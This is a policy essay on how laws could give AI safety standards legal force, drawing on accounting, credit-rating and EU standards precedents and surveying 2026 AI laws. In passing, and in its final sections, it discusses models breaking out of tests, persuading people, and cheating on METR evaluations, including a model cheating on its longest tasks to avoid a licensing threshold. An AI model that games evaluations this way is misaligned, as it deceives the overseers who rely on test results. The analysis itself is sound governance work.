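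AI companies have made several promises of this kind. The promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, has no such end date. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the accord's text, which commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

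Mondaq lists questions the accord leaves open, including who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test, and whether anyone will publish the results. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. When President Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he did not mention the FTC. The Cato Institute nevertheless suggests that the FTC could hold the companies to their commitments, but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

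That word would make an FTC case difficult. Nobody has defined robust controls, so it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to have them, but anyone can check whether it hired an auditor by a certain date. The White House added some dates on December 3. Besides the deadlines for auditors and internal standards, each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia.

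The December statement also changed the companies' September promise that their models would not access technical systems in "unintended" ways, replacing "unintended" with "unexpected". A developer that knows its agents sometimes break out of tests may expect a break-in that it did not intend, and the new wording might not cover it. The change may have been careless, but a standard-setter would have had to publish a draft and give a reason for it.

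The Paris call for AI safety and security, the November pledge on common technical standards that Cohere joined, has the same weakness. Six governments and ten AI companies backed it, but BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour law protects companies that follow a standard, without obliging them to follow it. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if its security programme conforms to a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer could report 12 incidents for another year without losing its protection.

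Courts may also consider a standard that no statute mentions. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Following common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but does not prove it. The Cato Institute thinks the White House accord could become such a custom and so affect companies that never signed it, although this would take years of litigation, and smaller companies had no say in the text.

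California considered a stronger safe harbour in SB 813, its law on independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the bill as introduced could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour if an approved body had certified their models. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is close to Hand's position and suits immature tests. A full safe harbour would protect a developer even from lawsuits by people injured by a hazard the test had missed, so the standard-setter would in effect decide who could win compensation.

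### Recognition by an agency

The SEC does not vote on each of the FASB's standards. It recognises the FASB itself, and the board's standards then count as "generally accepted" under securities law. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets the conditions. An accounting standard-setter must:

- be a private organisation whose trustees serve the public interest, with a majority who have had no ties to an audit firm for at least two years;
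- receive its money through the compulsory fee on listed companies;
- have a procedure for changing its standards promptly by majority vote;
- consider the need to keep them current, and how far they should converge with international standards;
- be able, in the SEC's judgement, to improve financial reporting and protect investors.

None of these conditions concerns the content of a particular standard. The SEC found in 2003 that the FASB met them, and new standards have since taken effect without a separate SEC decision on each one. If an agency recognised the AI Board in this way, the developer would have to report 19 incidents as soon as the second edition took effect, and reporting only 12 would be a violation.

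The SEC may recognise a standard-setter but doesn't have to, and NTIA quotes a clause that preserves the SEC's own authority to establish accounting principles. The SEC used that authority in 1978 to reject the FASB's rule on oil exploration. A recognised board therefore has a good deal of freedom, but only while the SEC is satisfied with it.

### Presumption of conformity and adoption after review

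European product law separates the requirement from the method of meeting it. The legislature sets an essential requirement, for example that a toy must not choke a child. The European Commission asks private standards organisations to write a harmonised standard that explains how to meet it, then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirement unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that it works.

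The presumption applies to the edition that the Commission has cited. When a second edition appears, the Commission normally cites it and sets a later date for withdrawing the first, so companies can use either until then. Our developer could safely report 12 incidents under the first edition until that date. If it reported 19 under the second edition before the Commission had cited that edition, it would have to justify its method.

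The EU treats accounting standards more cautiously. Under a 2002 regulation, listed companies have had to use the IASB's standards in their group accounts since 2005, but each standard becomes law only when the Commission adopts it. The standard must be consistent with a true and fair view of a company's finances, meet certain quality tests, and be "conducive to the European public good". EFRAG gives technical advice, member states vote, and the Parliament and Council can object. The public-good test allows politicians to reject a technically sound standard, but they must take public responsibility for doing so.

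The Commission used this power in November 2004, when it adopted the IASB's standard on financial instruments, IAS 39, with two omissions. One was an option to report a company's own debts at fair value. European bank supervisors worried that a bank in trouble would report a profit, because the market value of its debts falls as investors begin to doubt that it will repay them. The other was a set of restrictions on accounting for hedges, which are transactions meant to offset a risk. Several banks, especially in France, complained that these restrictions did not fit the way they managed interest-rate risk on customers' deposits.

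The EU adopted the IASB's 2005 revision of the fair-value option but has kept its hedging omission. The omission made European accounts slightly less useful abroad. In 2007 the SEC began to accept foreign companies' accounts without a reconciliation to American rules, but only if the accounts followed the IASB's own version of its standards. A government that edits an AI safety measure for local use should expect the same problem, because readers elsewhere will also want the figure calculated with the original measure.

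### Which edition is the law?

A legislature can also write the standard into law by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Static incorporation gives legal force to one edition, while dynamic incorporation automatically extends it to each new edition. The US Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, accepts only static incorporation, so an agency that wants to use a new edition must amend its rule. Agencies often don't, and some American workplace-safety rules still cite editions from the 1960s.

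| Route | Developer reports 12, under edition 1 only | Developer reports 19, under edition 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Breaks a promise to follow the current edition | Breaks a promise to follow edition 1 by name |
| Safe harbour | Keeps its protection until the grace period ends | Has protection if the law covers later editions |
| Agency recognition | Breaks the rule once edition 2 takes effect | Complies |
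| Presumption of conformity | Enjoys the presumption until the authority withdraws edition 1 | Must justify its method until the authority cites edition 2 |
| Adoption after review | Complies until the authority adopts edition 2 | Uses the wrong definition until then |
| Static incorporation | Complies until someone amends the law | Uses the wrong definition until then |
| Dynamic incorporation | Breaks the law once edition 2 takes effect | Complies |

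The order of the routes is approximate, since a company that ignores a recognised accounting standard faces worse consequences than one that forgoes a presumption. A careful developer could avoid the problem in this example by reporting 12 break-ins and 7 persuasions separately, because the second edition only adds cases. If the new edition also changed how to score a test in which the model cheated, the developer would have to calculate the result twice.

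For AI, static incorporation would leave developers reporting results from tests that their models had long since mastered. Dynamic incorporation would keep up, but it would also let the Board enlarge a legal duty by rewriting a definition. The second edition does exactly this, because persuading a person is arguably a different kind of conduct from breaking into a system. A statute could treat the two sorts of change differently:

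> A developer shall report under the edition in force on the first day of the reporting period. A new edition comes into force 90 days after the Board sends it to the Authority, unless the Authority rejects it and publishes its reasons. An edition that changes who must report, or what kinds of event or hazard they must report, has no legal effect until the Authority adopts it.

Under this clause, a better way of counting break-ins would become law within three months, but the Authority would have to vote on widening the definition to include persuasion. Until it did, the Board could publish the wider definition for voluntary use. Disputes would arise about which kind of change an edition makes, so the Board should have to state its view when it sends the text, and the Authority should be able to overrule it.

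### What American legislatures may delegate

American courts have long been suspicious of laws that let private parties regulate others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. The Court objected that the large producers were regulating their competitors, whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in 1940 because the commission made the decisions.

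A later dispute over trains is closer to AI standards because it concerned how to measure performance. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to work with the Federal Railroad Administration on standards for measuring punctuality. If a train's punctuality fell below 80 per cent for two consecutive quarters, another agency could investigate whether a freight railway had delayed it. Freight companies, which own most of the track, argued that Congress had let a private competitor help write rules for them.

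An appeals court agreed in 2013, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. In 2016 the appeals court objected instead that Amtrak had a financial interest in the result and that an arbitrator could impose Amtrak's preferred standards if the agency disagreed. In 2018 the court removed the arbitrator and let the rest of the scheme stand, since the agency could now refuse. Congress itself had chosen the 80 per cent, but the parties still spent years in court over who could decide how to calculate punctuality.

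Courts have recently applied the same reasoning to bodies that punish people. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could probably not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In 2022 an appeals court struck down rule-making by the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress empowered in 2020, because the FTC could do little more than check that the authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, and courts accepted the new arrangement, but in 2024 they disagreed about whether the authority could also investigate and punish.

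The Supreme Court's latest guidance is in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to estimate the cost of subsidising telephone and internet services, and relies on the estimate when it sets a charge on telecoms companies. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company only made projections and gave advice, and the FCC kept the power to decide. Days later, the Court told the lower courts to reconsider the horseracing cases.

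Together, the rulings favour a board that measures but does not punish, and whose members have no financial interest in the industry. They also require a public agency that can reject the board's work. The board can still be independent if the agency does not edit the board's text and requires any different measure under its own name.

The 90-day clause would be riskier, since a judge might regard the agency's silence as too little supervision. In the United States, requiring the agency to vote by a deadline on every edition that has legal force would be safer. State legislatures must also follow their state constitutions. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers tax other growers to fight a pest.

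### Free access to standards that have become law

Many standards organisations depend on sales of their standards, which creates a difficulty once a law incorporates them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, posted such standards online for free, and ASTM International and two other standards organisations sued it for copyright infringement. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. The ruling did not require the organisations to post the standards for free themselves.

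In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them. The case concerned crushed stone, covered by one of these standards, that James Elliott Construction had used under a youth centre in Dublin, where it swelled and cracked the building. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toys. In 2024 the Court ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse, because there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

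If a compulsory levy paid for the Board's work, it could publish every standard free and would have little trouble with these rulings. It should do so anyway if it wants small developers to comment on the standards. Secret test questions are a harder problem, because a developer could fairly complain if it were penalised under rules it was not allowed to read. The law should therefore incorporate the published method and treat the questions as test material, much as learner drivers know what the driving test covers and how examiners mark it but do not see the questions in advance.

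### What happened in Europe

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are writing them. In 2023 the Commission requested the standards by April 2025, but the experts could not agree in time. In October 2025 the associations decided to let small groups finish the delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on any draft that had passed an earlier one. This saved months but removed some of the due process that was supposed to make the standards credible.

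The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed to start them only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on a latest possible date if that came first. Until that date, the start of the law would have depended on how quickly a private committee worked. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. These dates still postponed the duties, and anyone harmed by such a system before then has less protection. A legislature could avoid the choice between waiting and enforcing an undefined duty by letting reporting rules come first, as the model mandate does.

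The Act also requires providers to reduce a system's risks until they judge the remaining risk "acceptable", but it does not set an acceptable level. A committee that set a level in its standard would be making policy. If the standard gave only a procedure for judging risk, each company would choose its own level. The presumption of conformity would protect companies in either case. Faster drafting will not fix this flaw, which seems more serious than the delay.

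Frontier models are instead covered by a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office drafted the code, and the Commission approved it in August 2025. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard exists, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them.

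Legislatures can also undo a standard after adopting it. The EU adopted its sustainability reporting standards in 2023, under a law that would eventually have applied to about 50,000 companies. In February 2025, after complaints about the cost, the Commission proposed cutting back the law. The Parliament and Council first delayed the duty for companies that had not yet started reporting, and in 2026 limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. EFRAG, which had drafted the original standards, was told to simplify them and produced a draft with 61 per cent fewer compulsory data points. In July 2026 the Commission adopted revised standards based on that draft.

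Exempting smaller companies from reporting is a policy decision, and elected politicians made it openly. The cut in data points is harder to classify. Some of the removed items were probably useless, and a technical body could have dropped them for that reason. But EFRAG was working towards a political target for reducing the burden, so readers cannot tell which items it removed for being bad measures and which for being expensive. EFRAG could have published which reason applied to each deletion. Companies that had already built reporting systems also lost part of that investment, which may make others slower to prepare for the next standard.

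### Who writes the standards in the new AI laws

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who writes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Each developer |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Each developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Each developer for its framework; nobody named for the audits |
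| California SB 813 | Enacted; designation criteria due by January 2028 | A state agency for verifiers' qualifications; each verifier for its tests |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; auditor registry due by January 2029 | The legislature and a state agency, for auditors' conduct |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot programme | The state |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Not settled; the Commerce Department would license verifiers |
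| Australian AI Standards | Announced; no draft law | Not settled |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company, with shared practices to follow |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. The framework must describe how the developer approaches national and international standards and industry best practice, but the law does not require the developer to adopt any of them.

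This already gives the Board's standard legal force over developers that commit to following it. If a developer wrote in its framework that it reports incidents under the Board's current standard, California could penalise it for reporting 12 incidents instead of 19. A developer that never mentioned the standard would have no such commitment to violate. SB 53 therefore discourages precise commitments, because developers that make them face more legal risk than those that stay vague.

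New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow the same pattern. Their common duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are a published framework, transparency reports, incident reports and registration with the state. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits, while California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties but allows employees to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

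Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of developers with revenue above $500 million. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

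Lawyers describe what the audit covers in different ways. Kalkar and colleagues refer to audits for "catastrophic risk assessments", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to an examination of model risks and mitigations. But DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on developers' frameworks. If that is right, a developer that had promised little would easily pass, which is also a weakness of the audits in Google's FARO plan.

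The statute also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and this is its largest gap. The phrase comes from finance, where it refers to a large body of published rules. Accountants also have professional standards for checking claims about subjects other than accounts, and could use them to decide how much evidence to collect. But those standards don't specify how many times to run a hacking test or how to score a model that cheats. Until some body writes such rules, each auditor will decide what is generally accepted.

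California has started with the auditors instead. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire one. An applicant for designation may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Two state-approved IVOs could therefore test the same model by different methods and reach figures that nobody can compare.

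An earlier draft would have addressed this more directly, through a state commission on AI standards and safety and audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted text includes neither. Instead, the agency must convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, among others, to help identify standards, and must report their findings to the legislature. The groups could develop into a standard-setter, but the law gives them none of the protections a board would need, such as members without ties to developers.

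AB 1405 regulates auditors' behaviour. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists rules against conflicts of interest and against negotiating for a job with a company during its audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because another state board already oversees them. A dishonest auditor could lose its registration, but auditors would still have no agreed measure to apply.

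Connecticut comes closest to dividing the work as the model mandate does, because the IVOs in its pilot programme (at most five under HB 5222) will apply the state's own risk standards. Tam describes Connecticut's approach as limited to internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, so the pilot may be a minor part of the state's AI policy. The pilot also leaves the state to choose both the acceptable risk and the technical measure, and a small state may struggle to find experts for the technical measure.

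In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to CAISI, the federal institute that tests frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the American bills state that standards are lacking and rely on existing guidance. The licensing agency would then have considerable influence over measurement, since it could refuse a verifier whose methods it disliked. If Congress wants a separate standard-setter, it should say so in the statute, because otherwise officials will settle the question through individual licensing decisions.

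The Australian AI Standards that the government announced on November 10 are a plan for legal duties, not technical standards. One duty would be to respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes. Depending on the drafting, that could amount to dynamic incorporation of documents that a body not yet named will write. The law firm Piper Alderman lists other unsettled points, including what counts as a serious risk and which incidents a company must report.

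A parliamentary committee has since filled in some details, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It wants Australia to align with international standards where appropriate, and suggests that developers who train their models abroad could satisfy the rules through the network of AI safety institutes. A mid-sized country has good reason to borrow measures from abroad, since developers might otherwise have to run separate tests for a small market. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on information about possible unauthorised activity that the law compels it to give to certain authorities. Regulators could still investigate independently. Protecting companies this way would encourage prompt reports under any definition of an incident.

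Before the audits begin, Illinois could fill its gap with an amendment modelled on Section 108. The amendment could let a state agency recognise a body's standards for AI audits as "generally accepted" if the body had independent trustees, broad compulsory funding and a procedure for changing standards promptly. The agency would keep the power to reject a standard or write its own, as the delegation cases suggest it should. New York and California could recognise the same body. Each state would still choose which developers must report and what penalties they face, but a developer with 12 break-ins and 7 persuasions would not have to explain a different total in each state.

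## When the law attaches consequences to a reported figure

Suppose a state licensed frontier developers and suspended the licence of any that reported more than 15 incidents in a year. The developer with 12 break-ins and 7 persuasions would keep its licence under the first edition of the Board's standard and have it suspended under the second, although its conduct was the same. The Board would in effect have made a licensing decision by choosing a definition, though its mandate forbids it to decide what follows from a result.

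When a tax, a licence or a ban depends on a figure, companies near the threshold have a reason to lobby whoever writes the rules for calculating it. They may also manage the figure themselves, for example by choosing when to record something or how to classify it. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's strong version of this, that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes", but the evidence from accounting is more mixed.

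### Taxing reported profit in the 1980s

American companies calculate their profit twice. Book income, which they report to investors, follows the FASB's rules, while taxable income follows the tax code. Brookings' *The corporate AMT* gives the example of a $1 million machine that lasts ten years. The accounts show a cost of $100,000 a year, but to encourage investment, Congress may let the company deduct the whole $1 million from its taxable income in the first year. A company can therefore report large profits and owe no tax. In 1985 the advocacy group Citizens for Tax Justice found that 50 of 275 highly profitable companies had paid no federal income tax between 1981 and 1984.

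Congress responded in 1986 with a broader 20 per cent minimum tax. From 1987 to 1989 its base included half the amount by which a company's book income exceeded its taxable income, after some adjustments. Each extra dollar of reported profit therefore cost an affected company 10 cents.

Suppose a company had a taxable income of $20 million and a book income of $100 million, with no other adjustments. Its ordinary tax for 1987, at 40 per cent, would be $8 million. The minimum tax, at 20 per cent, would apply to $60 million, which is the taxable income plus half of the $80 million difference, so the company would owe $12 million. If its accountants found grounds to report a book income of $90 million instead, the bill would fall to $11 million.

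Early studies concluded that companies did this. Gramlich examined accruals, which record income or costs at a different time from the cash, and found that companies used them to lower profits in 1987 and, in general, to raise profits in 1986, the last year before the tax. Dhaliwal and Wang, in *The effect of book income adjustment in the 1986 alternative minimum tax*, found that companies likely to face the tax had shifted items between years to reduce it.

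Gramlich later helped to reopen the question. Choi, Gramlich and Thomas (2001), in *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management*, re-examined five papers that had all found lower reported profits. They suspected that researchers with good reason to expect an effect are more likely to overlook a bias. They found possible biases in the choice of comparison companies and the estimates of accruals, and concluded that the extent of the manipulation "remains an unresolved issue".

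Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, shows that companies returning to their normal tax rates could have produced the whole apparent effect of the minimum tax. He followed 845 companies from 1981 to 1992 and compared those whose tax bills had averaged less than 23 per cent of book income in 1984–86, which were more likely to face the minimum tax, with the rest. After 1986 the gap between book and taxable income shrank in the low-tax group, as it would if those companies were avoiding the tax. But a company that pays unusually little tax for a few years tends to return to its normal rate, which also narrows the gap. The gap narrowed in the same way when Richmond sorted companies by their tax rates in earlier periods, before the minimum tax existed.

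He reports the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in book income for a 1 per cent change in the share of each extra dollar that a company keeps. The tax lowered that share from 100 cents to 90. Without the correction, the elasticity is 1.65, which would mean that companies reported about a sixth less profit. With the correction, it is −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.63 to 0.56). The data are therefore consistent with no avoidance, but also with a cut in reported profits of up to about 6 per cent.

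Richmond's explanation is that managers badly want to show investors high profits. The tax started from the same profit figure that investors read, so a company that lowered the figure to reduce its tax would also show investors lower profits. Companies whose managers received less of their pay in stock options seemed to avoid the tax more, though he calls this evidence only suggestive.

Some AI measures have a similar counterweight. A developer that understated its model's programming ability to escape a law would also put off customers. But customers don't choose a model for its ability to help make nerve agents or break into other companies' systems, so a penalty attached to those figures would only give developers a reason to understate them. Carmakers were in the same position with exhaust tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the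 official test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Congress meant to use book income only temporarily. From 1990 the law replaced it with "adjusted current earnings", a measure defined by Congress instead of accountants. According to GAO's *Experience With the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, the new measure was equally broad but based on tax principles.

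### Book income again in 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 again based a tax on book income, setting a 15 per cent minimum for companies whose adjusted profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years. UNC Tax Center's *Open Letter of Concern from 264 Accounting Academics* had warned against a forerunner of the tax. Michelle Hanlon and Jeff Hoopes, who wrote the letter, predicted that the FASB would gain some control over the tax base, that Congress might therefore try to influence the FASB, and that companies would report lower profits, leaving investors less well informed. They argued that Congress should change the tax code if it disliked the code's results. The FASB's chair, Richard Jones, told a meeting that the tax would be "an additional pressure" on the board's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book-Profits Tax Plan Imperils Independent Accounting* (2021).

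The first of these predictions soon came close to being right. Strategy, a software company formerly called MicroStrategy, holds a very large amount of bitcoin. Under the old accounting method, most companies wrote their bitcoin down when its price fell but did not write it up again when the price recovered. In December 2023 the FASB required fair value instead, a change meant to inform investors. Strategy's co-founder Michael Saylor welcomed it, according to CFO Dive. But gains on the bitcoin now counted as profit even if the company had not sold any. As the price rose in 2025, Strategy expected these gains to make it liable from 2026 for the minimum tax, which would not otherwise have applied.

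The government provided relief under a provision that lets the Treasury adjust reported income as it thinks necessary to carry out the law's purposes. The IRS's *Additional Interim Guidance for the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (September 2025) dealt with assets measured at fair value. Vedder Price's *IRS Provides Interim Guidance with Respect to Portions of Proposed CAMT Regulations* explains that companies may choose to leave out gains and losses on these assets that the ordinary tax code does not yet count. Strategy then announced that it no longer expected to owe the tax, and its shares rose, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Strategy Rises as Saylor Sees Exemption from Corporate Tax* (2025). The FASB did not have to change its standards, so investors can still see the gains in Strategy's accounts.

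The lobbying now targets Treasury, however. Bloomberg Government's *Who Won Gold with the Latest CAMT Guidance from Treasury?* (2026) lists five interim notices since the start of 2025 and describes the latest as "arguably the most taxpayer-favorable". Treasury is a better place for this pressure than an accounting board because its officials answer to an elected president for tax decisions.

The adjustments may also have weakened the tax. In Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026), Andrew Belnap and Hoopes cite a search of companies' annual reports for 2024 that found only 15 listed companies reporting that they paid the tax. Five of those paid a total of $572 million, while Congress's forecasters had expected more than $34 billion in revenue that year. Hoopes co-wrote the academics' letter, and company filings give a very incomplete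 picture of tax payments. But Brookings offers a plausible reason for low revenue, which is that the adjusted figure still allows many of the deductions that had let profitable companies pay little.

Investors did not seem to expect companies to avoid the tax through accounting. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* found that targeted companies lost about 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of their value as the bill moved through Congress. The companies best placed to manipulate their earnings did no better than the others.

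### Credit ratings in the rulebook

The US government relied even more heavily on private figures when it wrote credit ratings into its rules. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Bank regulators began using ratings in the 1930s. In 1975 the SEC began recognising particular agencies so that their ratings could help determine how much capital brokers had to hold. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were among the first it recognised.

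A 2001 bank rule tied capital requirements to credit ratings for securities made from pools of loans, such as mortgages. A bank counted securities with the top rating, AAA, at 20 per cent of their value and those rated BBB at 100 per cent, and usually needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the result. For $100 million of securities, this came to $1.6 million at AAA and $8 million at BBB. A change in a rating agency's method could therefore multiply the capital a bank needed for the same securities by five without any regulator voting on it.

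The rules also meant that some of the agencies' customers needed a rating whether or not they believed it. Many investors could not buy a security without a high rating, so the bank that created it had to get one. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

The use of ratings in regulation was only one cause. Issuers also paid for ratings and could choose between agencies, and the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices might fall nationwide. But the rules added to the damage. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that some federal regulations had required ratings and that reliance on misleading ones had harmed the whole financial system.

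In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave each federal agency a year to review its rules. The agency then had to remove every reference to credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011). Most of the Federal Reserve's references were in its capital requirements for banks, according to Orrick's *Section 939A*.

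Removing the ratings took much longer than the review. The SEC (2013) removed them from several rules and forms for investment funds after three years. It did not change Regulation M, which restricts trading by people involved in selling new securities, until 2023 (SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023)). *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) points to the difficulty of finding a valid alternative that everyone would accept.

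The replacements have weaknesses too. In Regulation M, the SEC turned to statistical models of credit risk, which Lizarraga considered harder to manipulate, but these also depend on someone's assumptions. For loans to foreign governments, American bank regulators adopted country classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, so they still rely on an outside body's figures.

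### How bank supervisors adjust the accounts

Bank supervisors start with the equity in a bank's accounts, which is what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. They then adjust this figure under their own published rules, many of which they have agreed internationally through the Basel Committee.

Suppose a bank reports equity of $10 billion, including $1 billion of goodwill, the premium it paid for another bank above the value of that bank's separate assets. The bank cannot use goodwill to repay depositors, so the supervisor subtracts it. The supervisor also subtracts a $200 million paper gain from a fall in the market value of the bank's own debts, the kind of gain that worried European supervisors about IAS 39. This leaves capital of $8.8 billion, and the supervisor then decides whether that is enough for the risks the bank has taken.

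Investors and supervisors can therefore use the same accounts for different purposes. In a recession, supervisors can give banks relief by changing an adjustment, without hiding losses from investors.

Supervisors can also adjust reported figures badly. When calculating regulatory capital, US rules let all but the largest banks ignore unrealised losses on securities they might sell before maturity. At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had about $2.5 billion of these losses. It had about $15 billion more on securities it planned to hold to maturity, which accounting rules left out of its equity and disclosed in a note. Depositors panicked in March 2023 and the bank failed. The supervisors' adjustment had made the bank look safer than it was, but anyone could undo it using the published accounts. If the FASB had changed its own rule to help the banks, outsiders might have had no other figure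 to check.

### A licence at 24 hours

Suppose a legislature requires a licence to release any model with a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need one if cheating counted as failure, which gives METR's estimate of 11.3 hours. It would need one if the cheating attempts were excluded, which gives 71 hours, or if they counted as successes, which gives more than 270 hours. The model, tasks and attempts are the same in each case, so if the Board chose the scoring rule, it would be deciding whether OpenAI needed a licence.

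The law would also have to deal with uncertainty. METR's confidence interval includes 24 hours whether testers count cheating attempts as failures or discard them. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be exempt if the law required a licence only when testers were confident that the horizon exceeded 24 hours, but covered if it required one whenever they could not rule that out. Choosing between these thresholds is a policy decision that depends on whether a government fears a dangerous release more than a needless delay.

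Each rule would also change developers' incentives. If cheating counted as failure, every cheat that testers detected would lower the horizon, so a developer whose model was close to 24 hours would have less reason to stop it cheating and might even welcome a very vigilant tester. Counting cheating as success would reward developers for preventing it, but would also treat a model that exploits a faulty test as if it could do a long programming job. If testers discarded the attempts, a model could avoid being classed as over the threshold by cheating on the longest tasks, which reveal the most about whether it has passed it.

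Current testing arrangements would not be strong enough to support a licence either. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. These terms are reasonable for a voluntary test, but if a licence depended on the result, they would let the developer block some findings that counted against it.

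The legislature could avoid handing the decision to the Board by copying the bank supervisors. The Board would require testers to publish all three results with their ranges, and the licensing agency would publish its own rule for using them. For example, the agency might use the lowest estimate but also require a licence if the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of its attempts at tasks longer than eight hours. A stricter government could use the 71-hour estimate. Both could rely on the same report, and OpenAI would have to argue with the agency about the 10 per cent threshold instead of lobbying the Board about how to score a test.

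### Thresholds for training and release

Most current laws avoid this problem by using computing power instead of a test of ability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues point out that this measure tends to rise with a model's abilities, that outsiders can verify it, and that it is available early. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, but can measure a time horizon only after the model exists.

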